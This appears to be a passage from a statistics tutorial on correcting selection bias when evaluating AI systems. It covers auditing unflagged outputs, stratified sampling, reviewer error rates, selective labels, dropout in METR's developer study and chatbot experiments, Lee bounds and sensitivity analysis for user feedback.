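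A company may also run several filters. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the correction to three screening tests by grouping cases according to their combination of results. Three yes-or-no filters produce eight combinations, and the company needs reviews of outputs from every one, including the combination in which no filter flagged the output.

Even when its condition holds, the correction can be very unstable. In the scan example, finding one diseased patient instead of two among the 40 with normal scans raises the estimated sensitivity from 77% to 87%, and finding none raises it to 100%. Cronin and Vickers describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% on this basis, though a single missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

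They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which doctors checked 10%. They estimated the AUC, which measures how well a test separates sick from healthy people and is 0.5 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. The true value was 0.75, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86. Checking everyone in a study of 100 people would have been about as precise.

An audit of only 200 of the assistant's unflagged outputs has a 37% chance of finding no bad ones. The point estimate would then be zero missed bad outputs, although as many as 1,500 would still be plausible. A company that reports a clean audit should therefore also report how many outputs it read and the resulting upper limit on missed bad outputs.

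### Where to spend the audits

Companies normally spend most of their reviewing time on flagged outputs, because they may need to act on those. This is an inefficient way to estimate the overall rate. With 4,000 reviews in total, reading 500 flagged and 3,500 unflagged outputs would cut the standard error from 155 to about 122.

Most of a model's errors can lie outside the high-risk group. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) scored 46,479 machine translations from Pali for risk and had a panel of language models label 3,000 of them. The panel found major errors in 28% of the 500 riskiest translations, compared with an estimated 2.9% of all the translations. But those 500 contained only 140 of an estimated 1,360 major errors, about a tenth.

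*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) proposes a pilot audit to decide which records to review next. In its LinkedIn data, misses accounted for an estimated 91% of the bias from AI labelling errors, based on a pilot of 350 records, so the next round of reviews went to unflagged records. But estimates from small pilots can be misleading. In a simulation where misses caused 12% of the bias, the estimate from a pilot of 400 records was 45%, with an interval from 12% to 80%.

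If the filter gives each output a risk score, the company can also group the unflagged outputs by score and audit a larger share of the riskier ones. The standard rule, Neyman allocation, makes the number of audits in each group proportional to the group's size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of its outputs that are bad. In this example, 8,000 outputs scored just below the flagging threshold.

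| Score | Outputs | Bad | Proportional audits | Neyman audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below threshold | 8,000 | 320 (4%) | 163 | 573 |
| Low | 90,000 | 170 (0.19%) | 1,837 | 1,427 |
| Standard error of total | | | 153 | 122 |

Proportional audits barely improve on a plain random sample, while the Neyman split is as precise as a random sample with about 1,200 more audits. The company then has to weight each group's result by the group's size. Each audited near-threshold output represents 14 others like it, and each audited low-scoring output represents 63. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring group, where the company can expect to find only two or three bad outputs. Auditing only near the threshold would avoid those large weights but miss all 170 bad outputs with low scores.

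How much the split between groups matters depends on the data. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark from 200 checked answers, grouped by how confident the model said it was. The typical error of the estimate was 4.56 points when they checked equal numbers from each group and 2.46 points when the numbers were proportional to group size. Neyman allocation with perfect knowledge of the error rates did only slightly better, at 2.41 points. GPT-5.5 got about a fifth of the questions wrong, and its answers were concentrated in the larger confidence groups, so checking equal numbers wasted labels on the small groups.

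In practice nobody knows p in advance. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) consider Neyman allocation generally infeasible for this reason. They instead sample from each group in proportion to its size, draw cases with higher risk scores more often within each group, and weight each case by the inverse of its chance of selection. On a company dataset where the model was wrong in 0.44% of cases, 500 labels chosen this way were as informative as about 3,200 random ones. The gain depends on how good the score is. On a breast cancer dataset, a poor score made sampling by score alone slightly worse than random sampling.

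Pinterest has used a similar method every day for over a year to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which draws each item with a probability proportional to its number of views times its risk score plus a small constant. The constant preserves positivity, because even an item with a risk score near zero can be drawn. Pinterest's estimates were only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports, which is a reason not to use complaints in place of an audit.

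Very rare failures still take a lot of reading to measure. The relative error of an audit is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of bad outputs found, so an error of 10% requires finding about 100 of them. That means reading 20,000 outputs if the failure rate is 0.5%, and ten million if it is one in 100,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead samples a model's possible answers to a chosen prompt and offers a more efficient way to estimate the probability of a harmful one, which is sometimes one in 10,000 or lower. To turn these per-prompt probabilities into a rate for deployment, the company would also need to know how often users send prompts like those.

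### When reviewers make mistakes

When bad outputs are rare, even a few false alarms by reviewers can outnumber the real cases. Suppose the auditors spot every bad output but also mark 0.5% of good ones as bad. In the audit of 2,000, they report about 20 bad outputs instead of 10, and the estimate of missed outputs doubles to about 980. If they instead raised no false alarms but missed a tenth of the bad outputs, the estimate would fall by only a tenth.

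If r is the share of bad outputs that reviewers recognise and f is the share of good outputs that they wrongly mark as bad, then

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (r − f).

Dobi and colleagues use this formula when f is large enough to matter. They estimate r and f from a random part of the same sample, because error rates measured on a convenient set of test cases may not apply. But f must be known very precisely when the true rate is also about 0.5%. A simpler safeguard is to have a second person check the 20 outputs that the auditors marked as bad. This takes little work and catches the false alarms, but not the bad outputs that the auditors missed.

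A company could also have a language model judge every output, which removes the selection but makes the result depend on the judge's r and f. Choi and colleagues calculated how many human labels are needed to measure those two rates well enough. Measuring them took fewer labels than checking random answers in only 6 of 56 judge-model pairings on the text benchmark, and in none on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time but would have required four times as many human labels as a direct check. When most answers are right, a judge that accepts nearly everything can score well but is little help in counting the wrong ones.

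Human and AI reviews can also be combined. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that assigning more of the human reviews to areas where the AI judge predicts human ratings poorly reduces the total number of human reviews needed by up to 12.9%. The reduction is largest when the judge is much better in some areas than in others.

### Selective labels

Machine-learning researchers study a related problem called *selective labels*. The main example in *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) is bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. A defendant kept in jail has no chance to return or fail to return, so a later audit can't fill in the missing outcome. Reviewers can still read an unflagged output later, so the methods below are second best for a company that can run an audit.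 They may help with old records if the company has already deleted the outputs.

Many correction methods use differences between decision-makers. Suppose three reviewers each receive 10,000 randomly chosen outputs, with a short summary of each, and open the ones that look suspicious.

| Worker | Opened | Found bad | Share bad among opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens few | 2,000 | 80 | 4% |
| Opens half | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
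| Opens most | 8,000 | 110 | 1.4% |

Because the company assigned outputs at random, each batch should contain about the same number of bad ones. The worker who opened 8,000 found 110 bad ones, so the true rate is at least about 1.1%. If all 2,000 unopened outputs were bad, the rate would be 21.1%.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, narrow such a range by extrapolation. They imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone, and estimate that judge's records from those of real judges with high release rates. Going from 5,000 opened outputs to 8,000 turned up 10 more bad ones. At the same pace, opening the last 2,000 would add about 7 more, for a rate of 1.17%. The estimate depends on the shape of the extrapolation. Extending the share of opened outputs that are bad in a straight line gives 0.96%, which can't be right because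 one worker has already found bad outputs amounting to 1.1% of the total.

Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, give conditions under which extrapolation is unnecessary. With two workers, their formula divides the difference in bad outputs found by the difference in outputs opened. Comparing the workers who opened the fewest and the most gives 30 / 6,000, or 0.5%, which is again impossible. The formula assumes that, among outputs with the same logged features, the difference between two workers' chances of opening an output is unrelated to whether the output is bad. This assumption fails when workers open the most suspicious outputs first. Chen, Li and Mao call the conditions for an exact answer too strong and derive bounds for cases where those conditions fail.

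*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise study decision-makers who act on information missing from the data. The 2026 paper gives an exact answer only if the recorded facts explain who was selected and every kind of case has some chance of selection.

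*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that positivity is rarely a reasonable assumption in this setting, because cases that look obvious to every expert never get a label. It relies instead on the experts' judgement where they consistently agree. For the three workers, that would mean treating an output as good if none of them would open it. The company assumed the same about unflagged outputs when it arrived at 0.6%.

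Comparing reviewers has another weakness. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a manual for such studies, requires that the choice of decision-maker affect the recorded outcome only through the decision. In a bail study, a missed court date counts the same whichever judge released the defendant. But a worker who opens more outputs may also be quicker to call them bad, which would violate this requirement. Someone else should therefore grade the opened outputs without knowing who opened them.

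Random assignment can also show which of two filters is better without an audit. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains a theorem by Ben-Michael and colleagues about trials that compare human decisions with and without AI assistance. Researchers can calculate the difference in accuracy even though some outcomes remain unseen, because randomisation makes the hidden outcomes alike on average in both groups. Suppose a company splits one model's outputs at random between two filters, and reviewers find 300 bad outputs with the first and 350 with the second. Both halves contain about the same number of bad outputs, so the second filter misses about 50 fewer, although nobody knows how many either one misses. The same reasoning fails for two models behind one filter, because one model may produce more bad outputs than the other.

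## User studies in which participants avoid or abandon a condition

When a participant in a user study refuses to do a task, there is no result to recover, whereas a company can go back and read an output that its filter missed. Participants tend to refuse when they dislike the condition they might get or have been given, and many programmers now dislike working without AI. If they withhold a task before random assignment, the comparison stays fair but covers fewer kinds of task, while giving up after they learn their condition may bias the comparison.

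### METR's developer study

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has run two experiments on whether AI tools speed up experienced open-source programmers. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they consider the second experiment's results unreliable.

That experiment began in August 2025 and has data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories (METR, 2026). The developers chose tasks from their own projects and described each one in advance. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, and the developer recorded how long it took. The treatment, A, is 1 if the developer may use AI. The outcome, Y, is the time the task takes, and S is 1 if the developer finishes it and reports a time.

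| Developers | Experiment began | Change in task time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning from the original group | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Newly recruited | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. The change from +19% to −18% also doesn't reliably measure how much the tools improved, because only 10 of the original 16 developers returned, and those who most disliked working without AI had the most reason not to.

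METR thinks these figures probably understate how much AI was speeding developers up. A growing share of developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, which made it harder to recruit and keep them. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier, though it believes their rising expectations of AI mattered more.

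This argument requires AI to help more with the missing tasks than with the submitted ones. Developers evidently thought it would, but in the first experiment they had overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. They could still be right about which tasks benefit most, and that is enough for the argument. The direction of the error is also less certain because some developers found it hard to report their time when they worked on something else while an AI agent ran, and some said the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions.

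### Tasks that developers withheld

Developers withheld tasks for fear of having to do them without AI, but they decided before METR assigned a condition, like people who volunteer for a test before a company assigns them a version. The assigned condition therefore didn't cause the selection, and the comparison is fair, though it covers only the tasks and developers that entered the study.

Suppose developers have 1,000 tasks and predict, for each one, how much time AI would save.

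| Predicted saving | All tasks | Submitted tasks | Actual saving with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 600 | 600 | 5% |
| Large | 400 | 100 | 40% |

The average saving is 10% across the 700 submitted tasks but 19% across all 1,000. Post-stratification by predicted saving recovers the 19%, since 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 40 = 19. The prediction is a pre-treatment covariate, so ordinary common weights are correct here.

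This works only if the researcher also counts the withheld tasks and both positivity and the separation condition hold. If AI would have saved 60% on the 300 withheld tasks, the separation condition fails, and post-stratification still gives 19% when the true average is 25%.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used METR's public data to explore how much the missing cases might matter. The overall speedup was 6%. It was 12% for tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. This somewhat supports METR's lower-bound argument, but TFD reports no confidence intervals and chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a large difference. In a separate model, the developer who gained most had an estimated speedup of 25%.

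TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have been unusually helpful for them. For tasks, averaging the observed 6% with a figure 7 points higher gives about 10%. For developers, averaging the top developer's 25% with a figure 7 points higher gives about 29%. The average of these two results is roughly 20%.

This is a what-if calculation with fixed 50:50 weights, not inverse probability weighting. TFD states that the method can't correct for selection and that the assumptions deliberately favour a large speedup.

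TFD's assumption that half the cases are missing seems too high. TFD bases this on two remarks by METR, one about developers who don't want to do half their work without AI and the other about developers who withheld *some* tasks. Neither implies that half the tasks are missing, and METR thinks the selection affects only a minority of tasks and developers. Most of the increase also comes from the large weight on one exceptional developer. Weighting only by predicted saving could not raise the estimate above 12%, even if every task belonged to the group with large predicted savings.

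### Tasks that developers abandoned

METR also found that some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to the no-AI condition. These developers already knew their condition, so this is post-treatment selection, which can bias the comparison even among the submitted tasks.

Suppose METR had assigned 100 tasks to each condition, with these results.

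| Task | Tasks per condition | Hours with AI | Hours without AI | Finished with AI | Finished without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50 | 2 | 2 | 50 | 50 |
| Long | 50 | 6 | 10 | 50 | 10 |

If developers finished everything, tasks would take an average of 4 hours with AI and 6 without it, a saving of a third. But they abandoned 40 of the long tasks they had to do without AI. The 60 tasks they finished without AI took an average of 3.3 hours, so AI appears to make work 20% slower.

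Weighting can correct this if developers' predictions identify the long tasks. Each of the 10 long tasks finished without AI then counts five times, which brings the average back to 6 hours. METR's analysis may already remove part of this kind of bias because, according to TFD, it seems to adjust for how long developers expected each task to take without AI.

Predictions don't help when a developer discovers only after starting that a task is harder than it looked. A post-treatment factor, such as whether the code passes its tests after two hours, might help if the researcher also records it for abandoned tasks and uses separate shares for each condition. Weighting can't correct the estimate for the developer who finished no tasks without AI, because positivity fails for that person. METR judged abandonment a smaller problem than withholding, so the reversal in the example is probably far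 more extreme than anything in METR's data.

### METR's later results

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which nobody had to work without AI. Participants all had eight hours to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model, and METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

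When researchers assign the task, participants can't withhold one, and when everyone gets AI, participants no longer have the main reason to refuse a condition. But the result measures the advantage of a newer model over an older one on a single task. It doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it, which the developer study was designed to measure.

METR has also used methods that don't assign participants to conditions, including an early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers. Their median answer was that AI tripled their speed. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. The developer study tended to lose enthusiasts, so selection may have pushed the two estimates in opposite directions. METR's own staff, who know how much developers overestimated AI's help in the first experiment, reported the smallest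 gains in the value of their work.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at a whole company instead of individual workers, and no participant could avoid a condition, but it also had no comparison group without AI. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks.

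### Dropout in chatbot experiments

Participants in a chatbot experiment can leave by closing a browser window, and they have more reason to do so in some conditions than in others. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed feminism aloud with a chatbot for about ten minutes on average, while a control group only recorded a short statement of their own views. This difference in effort could lead to unequal dropout.

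In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could talk people out of new conspiracy theories, and dropout was clearly unequal across conditions. They ran one experiment after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and another after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They randomly assigned half of the participants to a chatbot that argued against their theory, a quarter to a chatbot that discussed an irrelevant topic (cats versus dogs), and a quarter to a list of facts.

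| Experiment | Quit the debunking chatbot | Quit the irrelevant chat | Quit the fact list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 32 | 3 | 0 |
| Kirk | 28 | 12 | 3 |

For each participant who quit, the researchers used the belief rating from before the conversation as the final rating. With this substitution, the debunking chatbot lowered belief among people who initially believed a conspiracy theory by about 7 points on a 100-point scale in each experiment, compared with the irrelevant chat.

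Carrying the earlier answer forward keeps every participant in the analysis, but it assumes that the chatbot had no effect on those who quit. This assumption understates the benefit if the chatbot had begun to persuade them, and overstates it if the chatbot had strengthened their belief. In the Trump experiment, about 10% of the believers assigned to the debunking chatbot quit. If the conversation had raised belief by 20 points among those who quit, the average reduction would be about 5 points instead of 7.

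In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) instead excluded people who gave no rating after the treatment, 38 in one experiment and 26 in another. These exclusions were only about 3% of each sample, but that overall percentage doesn't show whether they were concentrated in one condition. If all 26 had been in the second experiment's main dialogue condition, that condition would have lost 7% of its participants and the others would have lost none.

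Costello and colleagues surveyed participants again one to two months later. They couldn't carry answers forward because the questions were about different conspiracy theories, so they used inverse probability weighting. They estimated each person's chance of returning, using demographics and the person's beliefs before and after the conversation. They did this separately for the debunking chatbot and for the two other conditions combined.

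Belief right after the conversation is a post-treatment factor, so this is mediator reweighting. It suits this setting well because the researchers measured that belief for nearly everyone, including those who didn't return. The separation condition still has to hold.

In the Trump follow-up, the weights made almost no difference. In the Kirk follow-up, the debunking chatbot lowered belief in other popular conspiracy theories by an estimated 3.3 points without the weights and 2.3 points with them. The interval for the weighted estimate ran from a 5.6-point reduction to a 0.9-point increase.

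### Equal dropout rates can hide bias

In the Kirk follow-up, about 86% of believers returned from the debunking condition and 82% from the others, a difference that chance could explain. But the kind of people who returned differed between conditions in a way that exaggerates the chatbot's benefit. Those who returned from the debunking condition were less inclined to believe there was a cover-up than those who stayed away, while those who returned from the other conditions were more inclined to believe it.

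Dropout can bias a comparison even when both groups lose the same share of participants. Suppose a study gives the old version of an assistant to 100 people and the new one to another 100, and each version satisfies 60 of them. Ten dissatisfied people then quit the new version in frustration, while ten satisfied people quit the old one because they already have what they need. Among the 90 people left in each group, the difference in who quit is enough to make satisfaction 11 points higher with the new version (60 of 90, or 67%) than with the old (50 of 90, or 56%).

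Researchers nevertheless often treat equal rates as reassuring. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 1,047 high school students in Taipei a chatbot tutor for a Python course. They randomly assigned half to practice problems that adapted to their progress and half to a fixed sequence. The adaptive problems raised final exam scores by 0.15 standard deviations. The analysis left out 26.2% of the adaptive group and 26.7% of the fixed-sequence group, and the researchers take the similar rates as evidence that the exclusions caused little bias.

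More than half of the 277 excluded students were on an accelerated final-year track, and the researchers excluded them regardless of condition. Random assignment would have divided these students roughly evenly, so counting them makes the two rates more alike. It would be more informative to compare only the 94 students who dropped out or missed the exam, looking at who they were as well as how many were in each condition.

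Comparing the students who remained in each group is a partial check for bias from dropout. In the adaptive group, 43.5% said their main motivation was to learn skills for the AI era, compared with 32.0% in the other group. Chance could produce one such gap among so many comparisons, and adjusting for motivation and other recorded traits only reduced the estimated effect from 0.156 to 0.150. Unrecorded differences, such as how well each student was coping with the course, could still bias the estimate.

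### Lee bounds

When no recorded factor explains who quit, researchers can still calculate the range of effects that fit the data. The economist David Lee published a widely used method for doing this in 2009. Suppose a study of the two versions of the assistant produces these results.

| Version | Assigned | Finished the study | Satisfied among finishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old (control) | 100 | 95 | 57 (60%) |
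| New (treatment) | 100 | 76 | 53 (70%) |

The raw gain is 10 points, but 24 people quit the new version and only 5 quit the old one. Those 24 may have been the hardest to please.

Lee's method assumes *monotonicity*, which means that assignment can change people's decision to finish in only one direction. Here, this means the new version may make some people quit who would have finished with the old one, but no one who would have quit the old version finishes with the new one.

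The 76 people who finished with the new version would then all have finished with either version. Because assignment was random, about 76 of the 100 controls should also be people who would finish with either. The other 19 of the 95 controls who finished would have quit the new version. To compare only people who would finish with either version, the researcher has to trim those 19, or 1 − 76/95 = 20% of the controls who finished.

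Nobody knows which 19 they are, so the researcher tries both extremes.

- If all 19 were satisfied, removing them leaves 38 satisfied controls out of 76, or 50%. The new version's 70% is then 20 points better.
- If all 19 were dissatisfied, removing them leaves 57 out of 76, or 75%. The new version is then 5 points worse.

The effect on people who would finish with either version therefore lies between −5 and +20 points, so either version could be better for them. These bounds don't include sampling error, which is about ±14 points for the raw difference because the study had so few participants.

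The researcher can also bound the effect on all participants by counting everyone who quit first as satisfied and then as dissatisfied. The new version would have satisfied between 53 and 77 of its 100 users, and the old one between 57 and 62, so the effect lies between −9 and +20 points. This range is only slightly wider than Lee's, but it covers all participants and doesn't require monotonicity.

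Lee bounds are much narrower than the range for all participants when both versions lose many people at similar rates. If 76 people had finished with each version, there would be nobody to trim, so both bounds would equal the raw difference, while the range for all participants would still be 48 points wide. That precision would depend entirely on assuming monotonicity, which rules out the possibility that frustrated people quit one version and contented people quit the other, as they did in the example with 90 finishers in each group.

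Monotonicity also fails in the current example if the new version retains some people who would have quit the old one. It can retain at most about 5 such people per 100, because only 5 controls quit. If it retains 5, the effect on people who would finish with either version could be anywhere from −13 to +28 points.

Trimming also works for outcomes with no upper limit, such as hours of work, where a researcher can't assign the missing cases a worst possible value. In the abandoned-tasks example, developers finished 100 tasks with AI and 60 without it. Removing the 40 longest AI tasks gives a lower bound of 20% less time, and removing the 40 shortest gives an upper bound of 60% more. The true effect on tasks that developers would finish in either condition is 20% less time.

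Costello and colleagues calculated Lee bounds for their chatbot experiments. In the Trump experiment, 89.8% of believers finished the debunking condition and 97.7% finished the irrelevant chat. The raw reduction in belief was 9.1 points, with bounds of 7.5 and 12.0. Allowing for chance widened the range to between 2.8 and 16.6 points, so under monotonicity, dropout can't account for the whole effect. The debunking chat's advantage over the list of facts is less certain. It was 4.6 points, with bounds of 1.8 and 9.0, but the range included zero after allowing for chance.

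Monotonicity is debatable in these experiments, because some people may quit when a chatbot challenges their beliefs while others get bored discussing cats and dogs. The calculations for the two experiments assume opposite directions, although the conditions are the same. In the Trump experiment, more believers stayed in the irrelevant chat, so the researchers trimmed that group. In the Kirk experiment, slightly more stayed with the debunking chatbot, 97.2% against 96.5%, so they trimmed the debunking group. Because they removed only 0.7% of it, the bounds on the reduction in belief were tight, at 7.4 and 8.2 points.

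## Check the correction and collect data that need less of it

Lee bounds hold only if assignment pushes everyone's decision to finish in the same direction, and mediator reweighting holds only under the separation condition. An analyst can't confirm either assumption from the logs, but can check how far a corrected figure depends on a few heavily weighted ratings and how badly the separation condition would have to fail before the company's decision changed. If a small failure would change it, the company needs different data, which it can often get easily because it decides whom to ask.

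### What the weighted ratings are worth

The usual measure of how much precision unequal weights cost is the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²,

where w is the weight of each rating. It equals the number of ratings when all weights are the same, and it shrinks as they spread out.

Suppose the old version in the finished-task example had 100,000 conversations. It would get 1,000 ratings of finished tasks with a weight of 50 each, and 5,000 ratings of unfinished tasks with a weight of 10 each. The weights add up to 100,000 and their squares to 3 million, so the 6,000 ratings give an estimate about as precise as 3,300 equally weighted ones would. The formula is a rule of thumb because it ignores how outcomes differ between groups. It implies a 95% interval of ±1.7 points around the estimate of 60%, but an exact calculation gives ±1.1 because users with the same L tend to agree.

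The analyst should calculate the figure for each version separately. *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) explains that the two groups' weights may be on different scales, in which case the pooled figure isn't the sum of the two separate figures.

The R-indicator, another common survey diagnostic, is misleading here. It is 1 minus twice the standard deviation of people's chances of responding, and values near 1 are meant to indicate representative responses. *weightflow* (2026), which describes a software package for weighting surveys, recommends it. In the finished-task example, half of the old version's users rate 2% of the time and half rate 10%, so the indicator is 0.92, yet the raw ratings are 20 points too low. When hardly anyone responds, the chances can't differ by much in absolute terms. At the Google coding assistant's response rate of 0.6%,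 the indicator could never fall below about 0.85. The ratio between groups' response rates is more informative.

Some of the variation in the weights may be unnecessary. In *Reweighting the RCT for generalization*, Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2024) study trials that are reweighted to match another population. They prove that weighting by a factor that differs between the two populations but does not change the treatment's effect makes the estimate noisier. Suppose an assistant serves phone and computer users equally well, but phone users rate 9% of the time and computer users 1%. With equal numbers of each, weighting by device would cut the effective sample size by 64% without removing any bias.

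Weights can be wrong even when the effective sample size is large. In *Selection in Surveys* (2021), Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues could check their weights because Statistics Norway linked their survey about the 2020 lockdown to official records on everyone invited, including people who never answered. Among people offered the largest reward, the share of respondents who had lost their jobs was 2.1 percentage points higher than in the population. Weighting by age, gender, immigration status and schooling increased that error to 4.6 points. *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization*, a genetic epidemiology paper, reports a simulation in which weights from a wrong model sometimes caused more bias than the selection they were meant to correct.

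### Trimming and doubly robust estimates

Analysts often trim the weights, lowering every weight above a cap to that cap, so that a few ratings don't dominate the estimate. Trimming makes the estimate more precise but moves it back towards the raw figure. The table shows the finished-task example with three caps.

| Largest weight allowed | Old version | New version | Apparent gain | Effective sample size, old version |
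|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (no trimming) | 60% | 72% | 12 points | 3,300 |
| 25 | 50% | 63% | 13 points | 5,000 |
| 10 (raw ratings) | 40% | 49% | 9 points | 6,000 |

Halving the largest weight adds the equivalent of 1,700 ratings but also adds 10 points of bias. This isn't worthwhile with thousands of ratings, but it might be with 30.

Trimming is usually milder in practice, and a common choice is to cap the top 1% of weights at the 99th percentile. In the simulations in *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches*, mild trimming never made an estimate less efficient, but heavier trimming sometimes introduced enough bias to make estimates from large samples less accurate. *Methodology of the Discrimination in the United States survey* reports that trimming changed nearly all of the main results by less than 1%, and none by more than 3%. Trimming may change estimates from AI feedback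 more, because the largest weights often belong to satisfied users who seldom rate. An analyst who trims should therefore report the estimate with and without the cap.

*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) points out that dropping the heavily weighted cases makes the estimate describe only the population that remains.

The doubly robust method from recommender systems also works for average quality. The analyst averages the predicted outcomes over all users, then adds the weighted average of the responders' prediction errors. Suppose the analyst wrongly predicts that 70% of the old version's users are satisfied, whether or not their task was finished. Among the original 10,000 users, the ratings of finished tasks contain 20 more thumbs-up than predicted, and those of unfinished tasks contain 200 fewer. Weighting the finished-task errors by 50 and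 the unfinished-task errors by 10 gives 7,000 + 1,000 − 2,000 = 6,000 satisfied users, or 60%, which is correct. If the predictions were right and the weights wrong, the errors would average zero within each group, and the estimate would still be 60%.

*Demystifying Double Robustness* (2007) reviews many estimators with this property. These estimators help when L combines many factors and the analyst trusts neither model completely, but they still require the separation condition. In *Collaborative Representations for Targeted Causal Inference under Outcome Selection*, de Aguas (2026) extends the method to post-treatment factors and warns that a response model built only to predict who responds can make the estimate worse.

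### How large a failure would change the decision

Suppose dissatisfied users are k times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. If a share p of the ratings are positive, the true share of satisfied users is

kp / (kp + 1 − p).

The formula is the same one that links thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts to quality, but here the analyst tries a range of values for k, the response rate of dissatisfied users divided by that of satisfied users, instead of choosing one in advance. If 60% of ratings are positive, the true positive share is 60% at k=1, 75% at k=2 and 88% at k=5. Values below 1 apply to products where satisfied users respond more.

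A comparison between two versions depends on whether k differs between them. Suppose 60% of the old version's ratings are positive and 70% of the new one's. If k is the same for both, the new version is ahead whatever the value of k. The true odds of satisfaction are each version's k multiplied by 1.5 for the old version and 2.33 for the new, so they are equal when the old version's k is 2.33 / 1.5 = 1.56 times the new one's. The new version's lead would disappear if dissatisfied users were twice as likely to respond as satisfied ones under the old version but only about 1.3 times as likely under the new.

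After mediator reweighting, the analyst applies the formula within each level of L and then combines the results. In the finished-task example, a k of 2.2 for the old version raises its estimated satisfaction from 90% to 95% for finished tasks and from 30% to 49% for unfinished ones. The old version's overall estimate is then 72%, which equals the new version's if the new version's k is 1. If both versions have the same k, anywhere from 1 to 5, the new version stays at least 5 points ahead.

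Whether 2.2 is plausible depends on the product. Users with unfinished tasks already rate five times as often as others, so a further factor of 2.2 for unlogged annoyance wouldn't be surprising. The factor seems less likely to apply to only one version, unless that version changed the buttons, the tone of its answers or the way it asks for feedback.

Star ratings need more than one k because people with moderate views may not respond, as Microsoft's guidance on feedback buttons warns. If they don't, the analyst has to vary the response rate for the middle scores separately from the rates at both ends.

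Without assumptions about the users who gave no feedback, an analyst can only compute worst-case bounds. At a 2% response rate with 60% positive ratings, satisfied raters make up 1.2% of all users and dissatisfied raters 0.8%. The other 98% could all be satisfied or all be dissatisfied, so the true share of satisfied users lies between 1.2% and 99.2%. If two versions of the model both had these figures, the difference between their true shares could be anything from −98 to +98 percentage points. Even in the Norwegian survey, where almost half of those invited took part, the worst-case range for employment before the lockdown was 30% to 83%, and the true figure was 57%.

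If the company believes that k lies between 1 and 5, the range shrinks from 1%–99% to 60%–88%. Reporting both ranges shows how much this assumption narrows the estimate.

### Designs that leave less to assume

The company can replace part of the assumption with randomisation. The table compares four designs.

| Design | What it identifies | Assumptions | Cost | Privacy limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
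| Request ratings in randomly chosen conversations | Quality over all conversations, if nearly everyone answers | People who ignore the request are few, or resemble those who answer | Interruptions | The company must log whom it asked, including people who ignored it |
| Vary the strength of the request at random | Whether response depends on quality, and the average among people who answer only the stronger request | The stronger request changes nobody's answer and puts nobody off | Rewards, including for people who would have answered anyway | Paying people may require knowing who they are |
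| Follow up a random sample of non-responders | Quality over all users, if nearly everyone in the sample answers | People who still don't answer are few, or resemble those who do | Staff time and rewards for each person | The company needs contact details and permission to use them |
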